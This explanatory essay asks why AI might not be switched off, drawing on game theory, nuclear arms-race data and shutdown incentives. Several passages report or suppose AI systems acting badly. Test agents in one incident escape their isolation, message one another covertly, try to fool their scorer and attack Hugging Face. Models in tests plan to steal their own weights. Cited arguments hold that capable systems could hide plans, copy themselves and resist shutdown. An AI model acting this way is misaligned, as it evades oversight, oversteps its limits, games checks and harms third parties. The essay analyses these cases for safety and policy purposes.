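# Why not just turn AI off? Arms races, coordination failure and the comparison with nuclear weapons

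## The objection and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that write, plan, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. The most capable systems run on specialised chips in data centres, and the few companies that build them are called frontier developers. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, warn of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. People who hear this warning often ask why nobody could simply switch such a system off. Part of the answer is technical, but the larger part is rivalry among the companies and states that build AI. People often explain this rivalry by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which states could dismantle but still keep in the thousands.

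The objection is strong because an AI model needs chips, electricity, cooling and usually a network connection. Companies own the machines, governments have legal power over the companies, and either can cut the supply. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's remark about robots that people "always have something to stop them". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, makes the same point more carefully in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). He says that a local cut-off switch is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests also building the switch into the chips, so that each one works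 only while a message from the authorities arrives every minute. Stopping the messages would then also stop a system that had spread to machines nobody was watching, provided those machines used such chips.

### What "turning it off" can mean

The objection is much stronger for some meanings of "turning it off" than for others. The phrase may mean stopping one misbehaving system, as when an engineer shuts down a program that has broken into someone else's computers. It may also mean that one company withdraws its models, or that everyone stops building more capable models.

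The phrase "kill switch" now covers all of these. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 that deals with single systems and single companies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI goes much further and calls on governments to cap compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, much as they have controlled uranium. The group expects such a cap to halt the most dangerous work and leave 99% of useful development alone.

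"People can stop it" is true of different people in each case. For a single system, "people" means an operator with access to the machines. For a withdrawal, it means the heads of a company, or an official who can give them orders. For a general halt, it means every company and state that could build advanced AI. These do not act as one body, and each can switch off only its own machines. Vermeer thinks the local switch is trivial but describes doing the same on a global scale as "an almost impossible thing to do".

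A party that stops alone may also achieve little. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, and Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the reasoning that a country without advanced AI would still have to live with the superintelligences (AIs that far exceed human ability in nearly every field) that American companies create. This reasoning is about what rivals do after somebody uses an off switch, not about the switch itself.

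### The technical reply and the human reply

One technical answer to the objection is that a sufficiently capable system might hide its plans, copy itself to other computers or otherwise resist, so that attempts to turn it off fail. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument and adds that the system could escape before its operators notice anything wrong. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that artificial agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

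The human reply is that those who are able to stop AI may choose not to. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* sets aside whether an emergency button would work and considers whether anyone would press it. Roko (2023), in the forum post *Why can’t you just turn it off?*, answers, "People won't want to turn it off." Even Vermeer, who regards the switch itself as easy to build, agrees about the incentives.

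One could respond that people will want to stop once the danger is plain. Roko argues that people may not take the threat seriously early on, and that by the time they do, the system may be too powerful to stop. A commenter under the post thought people would act early if a similar system had already killed on a large scale. Both are guesses about behaviour that nobody has yet observed, but Roko's shows how the two replies can work together, since human delay gives a technical problem time to grow.

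They are still independent. Even if engineers solved the technical problem completely, and every AI system shut down immediately when its owner ordered it to, the owner would still have to decide to give the order, knowing that competitors might not do the same. The discussion below is about the human reply.

Nuclear weapons make that reply easier to see, because the technical one does not apply to them. A warhead cannot hide or copy itself, and engineers know how to take one apart. Thousands remain because no owner wants to disarm while its rivals stay armed. A teaching text from the Basel Peace Office explains why arms races are so hard to end, using the example of two governments that must decide whether to build nuclear weapons. If AI is like this, each owner needs both a working off switch and some reason to believe that the others will use theirs. AI models differ from warheads in many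 ways, including their commercial value, so the comparison illustrates the human reply but does not prove it.

### Two states that can arm or hold back

In a collective action problem, each party acts in its own interest and helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. The standard example is a pasture open to every herdsman in a village. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the income from it but bears only a share of the damage to the grass, so everyone adds cows and the pasture fails, even though nobody is stupid or malicious.

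Game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, distinguishes several problems of this sort. In a simple example, two rival states, A and B, must each choose whether to arm or hold back without knowing the other's choice. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's ranking and the second is B's. The tables can be used to find any equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

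In the prisoner's dilemma, arming is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Zagare, in *Game Theory*, gives these rankings:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A therefore does better by arming in either case, and the same is true of B. Both arm and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Neither gains by disarming alone, since its payoff would drop to 1. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

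Trust does not solve this game, because arming would be A's best choice even if A were certain that B would hold back. But playing repeatedly can help. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that arming is the only rational choice when the two sides play once, but not when they expect to keep playing indefinitely, because each would then give up the power to arm if the other did the same.

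The same logic applies to larger groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a public goods game, in which players can pay into a common fund that is multiplied and then shared equally. Suppose ten players have one unit each and the fund triples. A player who pays in their unit gets back only 0.3 of a unit from that payment, so they do better to keep it, whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 3 units if everyone pays and only 1 if nobody does. If there are twenty players and the fund still triples, the contributor's own return falls to 0.15, which strengthens the incentive not to pay. A government can make everyone in a country contribute, as in the example of taxation for national defence in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, but states have no government above them to do this.

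The stag hunt differs in that each side likes joint restraint best. Each side does best to hold back if the other does too, and to arm if the other does not, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds them all well, but if any of them leaves to chase a passing rabbit, the stag gets away.

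| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 (equilibrium) | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, and two states can get stuck in the worse one even if neither wishes the other harm. Jervis lists some of the ways this can happen: the other hunter might not understand the situation, might chase a rabbit on impulse, or might suspect a third hunter of planning to desert. Voicing that suspicion makes things worse because it gives the others reason to expect desertion.

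The trust needed for joint restraint depends on how bad it is to be betrayed. If we treat the numbers in the table as amounts rather than ranks, and *p* is the chance that B holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better for A when *p* is above one half. If betrayal is catastrophic, so that A's payoff for holding back alone is −10 instead of 1, restraint is better only when *p* is above 12/13, or about 92%. Below that, A does better by arming, even though it still likes joint restraint best and may think B quite trustworthy. Jervis makes the same point with a hunter who takes the rabbit because he will starve without a meal today.

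In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Each side most wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes when neither does.

| Chicken | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (equilibrium) |
| A arms | 4, 2 (equilibrium) | 1, 1 |

Each side's best choice is now the opposite of the other's. If A is sure that B will arm, A does better to hold back and get 2 than to arm too and get 1. The side that looks more willing to crash therefore has an advantage, which gives both sides a reason to bluff and to commit early. W. W. Norton notes that scholars usually think of nuclear crises as games of chicken, and that when both sides will run high risks to win, a small misjudgement can have horrific consequences.

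Which game a state is in depends on whether it would rather arm alone than have both sides hold back, and whether it would rather have both sides arm than be the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state prefers to arm whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, it prefers to arm only if the other side arms, and in chicken, only if the other side holds back. A state that prefers to hold back whatever the other side does has no reason to arm.

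Rivals need not have the same preferences. Suppose that A has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms whatever B does, while B has those of a stag hunt and would gladly hold back if A did too. If B knows A's preferences, it arms as well, and they end up in a race that both like less than joint restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the argument requires only that each side be rational and know how the other ranks the outcomes. Reassurance therefore won't stop a rival that prefers to arm whatever the other side does, though it may be enough to prevent a race when both sides have stag hunt preferences.

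### The security dilemma

The tables assume that both sides recognise arming for what it is, which governments can seldom do. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis contrasts this with safety at home, where bars on the windows alarm only burglars. But a navy strong enough to protect a country's shipping is also strong enough to raid a neighbour's coast, so the neighbour has to plan for what the ships could do. If it builds ships of its own, they look like a threat to the first country. Intentions are not a reliable guide either, because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

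Jervis argues that the fear of holding back while the other side arms drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single betrayal would ruin has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Restraint also becomes more likely when joint restraint brings greater benefits, when a state gains less by arming alone, when an arms race would do both sides more harm, and when each side expects the other to hold back. For Jervis, the most favourable case is a state that would lose little if a rival cheated but a great deal in the long run if cooperation broke down.

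Not everyone accepts that these games describe world politics. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the American Political Science Review, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences scholars attribute to it. Even W. W. Norton, whose primer teaches the games, calls them closer to metaphors than to accurate representations. Real governments have more than two options, often move in turn, and can be badly wrong about what the other side wants. A payoff table shows what follows from a given set of preferences, but determining whether a particular government or company has those preferences requires evidence about what its leaders want and fear.

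## Why nuclear arsenals have not been dismantled

Nine states own nuclear weapons. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. In the table, usable warheads are those that the armed forces have deployed or could deploy after some preparation. Retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled.

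| State | Usable, 2025 | Usable, 2026 | Retired, 2026 | Total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | – | 60 |
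| All nine | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Their retired stock shrank by 265 during 2025, while the number of usable warheads worldwide rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of these, largely because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate of its shorter-range weapons, so the 40 warheads added by China, India and North Korea are clearer evidence of growth.

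SIPRI expects the world total of nuclear weapons to start rising again in the coming years, as dismantling slows and new deployments speed up. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's in March 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026.

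Nine governments still have 9,745 usable nuclear warheads because they want to keep them. Engineers dismantled a few hundred warheads last year, but only ones that their owners no longer wanted.

### What an owner risks by going first

These governments say that they keep nuclear weapons for deterrence, which means preventing an act by credibly threatening to retaliate. On this view, the weapons serve their purpose without being launched. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this way of thinking the security model. According to this model, no higher authority protects states, so a state whose rival gets the bomb must either build its own or find an ally that has one. The model holds that the Soviet Union built the bomb in response to the United States, Britain and France to the Soviet Union, China to American threats, India to China, and Pakistan to India.

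The same chain makes disarmament hard. Pakistan would be exposed if it gave up its weapons while India kept some. India could not safely match Pakistan's disarmament, because it is also arming against China, and China has the United States to consider. An agreement between two nuclear states therefore often leaves one of them facing a third. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, expect allies that rely on American weapons for protection, such as Japan and South Korea, to insist on especially strict checks before anyone disarms.

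A state that disarms before its rivals faces most of the risk in the last few cuts, when it could lose its second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state with thousands of warheads can scrap half of them and keep that ability, which helps explain how Washington and Moscow could cut so deeply after the Cold War while trusting each other little.

States without nuclear weapons have done better at restraining one another. On the security model, each would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but its neighbours would probably respond by building their own weapons, so it accepts having none as long as they have none. Sagan explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helps these states by giving each some confidence in the others and some warning of a breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement fast enough to gain an advantage. Rivals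 can therefore coordinate on having no weapons when they start with none, but the nine nuclear states would start with thousands of finished weapons, and each would have to wonder whether the others had really destroyed theirs.

### Ten hidden warheads

If two rivals have 4,000 usable warheads each, roughly as Russia and the United States do, neither gains a meaningful advantage by secretly keeping ten more, because it still could not attack without suffering retaliation. A surprise attack that destroyed 95% of the victim's warheads would leave 200. Even if each of the ten hidden warheads then destroyed ten of those, the victim would have 100 left, enough to ruin the attacker's cities.

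With 100 warheads on each side, the same attack leaves the victim with five, and ten extra warheads might be enough to destroy those. If both sides agree to go to zero and one secretly keeps ten, its rival has none. The cheating side could destroy ten cities, or the laboratories and factories where the rival would build new weapons, or threaten to do so. A small hidden stock therefore gives a bigger advantage when the honest side has fewer warheads. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

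Perkovich and Acton trace this argument to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who pointed out in 1961 that inspections would have to become stricter as arsenals shrank. Past treaties did not need very strict inspections. When the United States checked Soviet compliance with a 1987 ban on medium-range missiles, it inspected enough to be sure that fewer than 50 missiles of one banned type remained. Each could carry three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have hidden almost 150 warheads without reaching the number that American officials considered militarily significant.

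Inspectors looking for ten warheads would have a far harder job. Detectors cannot pick up a shielded warhead from more than a few metres away, and Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, remarks that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Inspectors cannot rely on official records either. When the United States compared its records with its actual stocks in the 1990s, it found 2.8 tonnes less plutonium and 3.2 tonnes less weapons uranium than recorded, which Perkovich and Acton estimate is enough for about a thousand warheads. Britain made the same comparison and found more material than its records showed. Decades of measurement errors would produce such gaps even without cheating, but the gaps would also make cheating very easy to hide. Perkovich and Acton report that a former Chinese nuclear official said the uncertainties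 in the American and Russian accounts were larger than everything China had ever produced.

A nuclear-armed state would also have to trust eight others. In the stag hunt described above, a state facing a catastrophic betrayal did better to hold back only if it was at least 92% sure that the other side would too. If any one of the eight could cause the same catastrophe by cheating, and each is independently and equally likely to keep its word, the state would need to be about 99% sure of each one. At that level, the chance that all eight keep their word is 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92%.

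Perkovich and Acton think Wiesner's argument may exaggerate the difficulty. Wiesner assumes that distrust stays the same as arsenals shrink, but years of successful inspections might reduce it. They cite the arms-control analyst Steve Fetter's suggestion that inspections may need to get stricter only until arsenals fall to around 100 warheads. Reliable punishment for cheats might also make up for imperfect inspection. Both replies are reasonable but untested. As of 2009, no state had ever let others verify the dismantling of even one warhead from start to finish.

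### The race to rearm

If all nine nuclear-armed states destroyed their weapons, they would still know how to make them. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but Schelling, an economist who did much to shape the theory of deterrence, thinks a country that has already built some might need only weeks. A responsible government would keep some plutonium or enriched uranium in case a major war looked likely, and would have to assume that others had done the same. Once war threatened, each would rush to rearm because it expected the others to.

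The first country to rearm would have a strong reason to act before its rivals caught up. It might bomb their nuclear plants, or demand that they surrender or admit inspectors. Schelling stresses that these actions "would be in the interest of self-defense". He concludes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that former nuclear powers would keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of one another's facilities to strike.

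Perkovich and Acton give little weight to the common remark that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented. Nobody can disinvent the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer either, yet governments banned them with great success. This is a fair answer to the remark but a weaker one to Schelling, because a state that secretly makes ten bombs might dictate terms to its neighbours, while a factory that secretly makes a banned refrigerant just earns some money.

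In 1984, the journalist Jonathan Schell proposed that states give up their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them within weeks, so that anyone tempted to cheat would expect a quick response. Perkovich and Acton find two weaknesses in this proposal. Inspectors would have to know where the factories were, which might reveal targets to an enemy. And a government that began rebuilding in a crisis, perhaps only to show resolve, could set off the race that Schelling describes.

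Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, objects that Schelling's case depends on nuclear weapons being irresistible in a crisis. Schelling's own evidence gives this objection some support. He counts about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them. But most of these wars did not threaten the survival of the nuclear-armed state, which is when he expects restraint to fail.

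### Interests at home

This section has so far treated each state as a single player worried about its safety. Sagan doubts that this explains every case and offers two other models. In the domestic politics model, scientists, military officers and politicians promote the bomb because it brings them money, prestige or votes, and they look for foreign threats that justify it. In the norms model, a government builds the bomb, or refuses to, because of what the choice symbolises about the country's modernity and identity.

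India is Sagan's main example of domestic politics shaping nuclear decisions. China tested a bomb in 1964, and on the security model India should have rushed to build one or sought a nuclear ally's protection, but it did neither consistently. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought a bomb too expensive, while the head of the atomic energy commission, Homi Bhabha, lobbied for one with much lower cost estimates. Bhabha's successor opposed the project and halted it. India tested a device only in 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was facing riots, a recession and a railway strike. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister two days before. Public support for Gandhi then rose by a third. Sagan does not claim this proves her motive, and even the scientists who pressed for the test could not say what it was.

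The same sorts of people can keep an arsenal from being dismantled once it exists. Perkovich and Acton expect weapons laboratories to push to retain their staff and equipment, and opposition parties to attack any government that seems ready to give up the last warheads. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81% more than first planned, and that officials dismissed apparently viable and potentially far cheaper alternatives before approving it. This is consistent with domestic interests influencing the decision, although a government worried only about Russia and China could also have chosen badly.

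Domestic interests probably do not fully explain nuclear arsenals. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, a comparison of several countries' decisions, finds that politics and norms matter but that security concerns underlie both. Still, to the extent that Sagan is right, a promise by rivals to disarm would not be enough, because the laboratories and the politicians would still want their weapons.

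### What states may have learned from Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals on its soil, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in a 1994 memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

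Many people have drawn the lesson from Ukraine that a state should never give up nuclear weapons in exchange for promises. According to the security model, as Sagan reports it, Ukraine could disarm because American assurances made the weapons less necessary and because its people did not see Russia as a serious military threat. Russia's conduct overturned that belief, and the assurances did not stop the invasion. A state that disarms has to rely on a judgement about how its neighbours will behave for decades, including under future leaders.

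Ukraine's case is weaker evidence than it first appears, since Ukraine could not have used the weapons without first taking control of them, and nobody knows how Russia would have responded to an attempt. Other states have not rushed to build their own weapons either. North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, is still the newest nuclear-armed state. But demand for protection by other countries' nuclear weapons has grown. Polish officials have said they would welcome American nuclear weapons on Polish territory, and Sweden's prime minister said in January 2026 that the country had begun discussing nuclear cooperation with France and Britain. Kristensen and Korda attribute such discussions among NATO members to worsening relations with Russia and doubts about American support. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, adds that some world leaders now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against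 attack. The demand for protection and the belief that nuclear weapons prevent attack give states that already have them a reason to keep them.

### Whether keeping the weapons is a failure at all

The obstacles described so far could prevent nuclear-armed states from eliminating their arsenals even if all of them wanted to. People also disagree about whether they should want to.

Perkovich and Acton think nuclear arsenals should be dismantled. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons will not accept ever tighter inspections indefinitely while others keep theirs. Above all, as long as large arsenals stand ready to launch, somebody may one day use them. Even a small annual risk adds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war were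 1% a year, a figure used purely for illustration, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. In *Eyes on the Prize*, Doyle also wants states to stop using nuclear weapons as instruments of security strategy, though he warns that nobody has yet defined "abolition".

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans their possession, came into force in 2021. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) describes a growing majority of states that reject these weapons. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and the Monitor counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence.

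The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from 1981 onwards that nuclear weapons keep the peace because they make the consequences of a major war so obvious that leaders avoid one. He thought their slow spread to more countries might even be good. Schelling's claim is more modest. He supports large cuts but doubts that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some, and he thinks advocates of abolition have not done the analysis needed to show that it would be. He names Charles Glaser, who wrote on the instability of small arsenals, as one of the few others who have openly questioned the goal of abolition.

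The evidence that nuclear weapons deter war is inconclusive. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, which fits Waltz's theory, but trade, alliances and luck may also have contributed. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles. Haggag sees the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence, since nuclear weapons did not prevent it, while a follower of Waltz could point out that both sides took care not to escalate. Schelling argued against abolishing nuclear weapons in 2009 partly because he saw no arms race coming among the existing nuclear powers. That part of his argument is weaker now that arsenals are growing and the last American-Russian limits are gone.

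If Waltz or Schelling is right, the nuclear powers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would still most like to be the only one armed, but would rather both sides had weapons than neither. Both sides arming is an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is not a collective action problem, because they have no better agreement to reach. Keeping the weapons would then be a choice, though perhaps a mistaken one.

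The explanation may also depend on the number of warheads. An argument for having some nuclear weapons does not by itself justify having 4,000. Schelling thinks drastic reductions make sense even without much further study. Even scholars who favour the security model accept that bureaucratic battles can decide whether a state builds 500 missiles or 1,000. One could therefore argue that each side keeps its last hundred or so warheads by choice, and has the thousands beyond those more because of rivalry and domestic interests.

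The history of nuclear weapons shows that governments can keep dangerous things they know how to dismantle. It does not show that they are trapped, although people who use warheads to explain why nobody will turn AI off tend to assume that all the owners would rather be rid of them. A company or state that keeps building more capable AI may likewise be afraid of falling behind, but it may also think the technology is worth the danger, or some people inside it may benefit from continuing. One way to distinguish these motives is to ask whether it would stop if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. If so, a verifiable agreement could solve the problem. Otherwise, it would first need to be convinced that the danger outweighs the benefit, because an agreement would require it to give up something it wants.

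## Why those who could switch AI off may not do so

Rivals are only one reason why a dangerous AI system might keep running. Even a company with no competitors would have to complete six steps to stop one. Someone has to notice the danger and convince others that it is real. A person with authority has to order the shutdown and accept the consequences. Engineers then have to stop every copy, and the system has to stay off. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time. The 90% is invented, but a shutdown can quite easily fail even when every step is likely to succeed.

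A July 2026 break-in shows how these steps went at one company. OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the research organisation's members and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and did comes from the company itself.

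### Noticing the danger and believing it

Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a discussion with British Foreign Office officials, describes properties that make a system hard to unplug. Two of them, speed and the difficulty of perceiving the danger, are closely related, because people who see trouble early have more time to react.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the software service that hosted the board. Engineers found that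 agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alarm on 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm. By then the attack on Hugging Face had died down. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July.

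OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already received an alarm two weeks before it and let the test continue. Their decision is understandable, because probing a network is roughly what an agent is supposed to do in a hacking test.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that when models in tests planned to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), companies replied that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. Each of these replies may have been correct, but companies can give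 the same replies after any such test.

Monitoring also misses things. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

OpenAI's new procedure deals with disbelief more directly than a better detector would. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the most serious alarms its teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June someone needed a reason to stop the test.

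### Giving the order

Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. When OpenAI rebuilt the overloaded service in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. The company has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, which suggests this was unclear before.

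The essay by Second Thoughts points out that whoever can switch an AI off will often work for the organisation that builds it, with money, a career and friendships at stake. Such a person also has little to gain from being right. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, people would have seen only the delay, with no explosion to show that it was necessary. This makes it tempting to keep waiting for slightly better evidence. The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people could not get out.

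### Accepting the cost

A shutdown can impose very large losses on particular people, while the benefit, a lower chance of some uncertain disaster, is spread across everyone. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when a jury decided Elon Musk's lawsuit against it in 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. That is about ten times the $86 billion valuation at which employees were preparing to sell shares in late 2023. If a shutdown reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, its shareholders would lose about $43 billion.

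Some of those shareholders would have to raise the alarm or carry out the order. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam confirmed in court that his stake was worth more than $10 million, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported, so the same 5% fall would cost him at least $500,000. The former executive Ilya Sutskever put his stake at about $7 billion, up from $5 billion six months earlier, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Owning shares gives people a reason to hope that a danger is not real, although they could still act on it.

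Even limited precautions cost money, though far less than withdrawing a product would. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

Customers who own no shares in an AI company can also oppose a shutdown. Sourbut compares widely used AI to companies that are "too big to fail", because things people value come to depend on it. If a hospital used a model to schedule operations, or a benefits office used one to process claims, switching it off would immediately harm patients and claimants. Their objections would be reasonable, and a minister would hear them before seeing any benefit from the shutdown. Sourbut also expects resistance from people who have come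 to see an AI system as a friend or partner. Second Thoughts suggests keeping advanced AI out of critical systems and avoiding reliance on any single design.

AI companies are also becoming dependent on their own models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, switching off all of OpenAI's models in an emergency would also disable much of the company's security.

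### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, is often used as evidence that people will not want to turn AI off. The company's nonprofit board, which had ultimate control, dismissed him on 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors also pressed the board to reverse its decision, and Altman returned within days.

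Both Second Thoughts and the post *Why can’t you just turn it off?* treat this as a trial run for switching off AI. In their reading, the board did the equivalent of switching AI off, and then people who stood to lose money made it reverse the decision.

The board's stated reason does not fit this reading well. The directors said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them (O'Brien, 2023). The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but testimony in the Musk trial supports it. Sutskever, who was on the board in 2023, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*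 reports that board members and executives described dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and that Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

OpenAI's employees were reacting to a sudden dismissal that the board had barely explained, so nobody asked them to choose between their shares and public safety. A commenter on the Second Thoughts essay draws the opposite conclusion to the essay, arguing that switching off an AI would work but "you better have an actual reason to do it". Money may still have played a part, since senior employees expected millions from the share sale, which Altman's departure would probably have ended. But loyalty to Altman and anger at the board could have led employees to sign even without that incentive.

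The episode is better evidence of the limits of a board's authority. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the employees' letter even alleged that the directors thought allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The board still lost, because employees could do the same work at Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. A board that tried to shut down a dangerous model might also face a threat by employees to leave, and if they left, the work would continue elsewhere. One commenter under *Why can't you just turn it off?* replied that making people start again at another company would at least slow them down.

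### Stopping every copy and keeping it off

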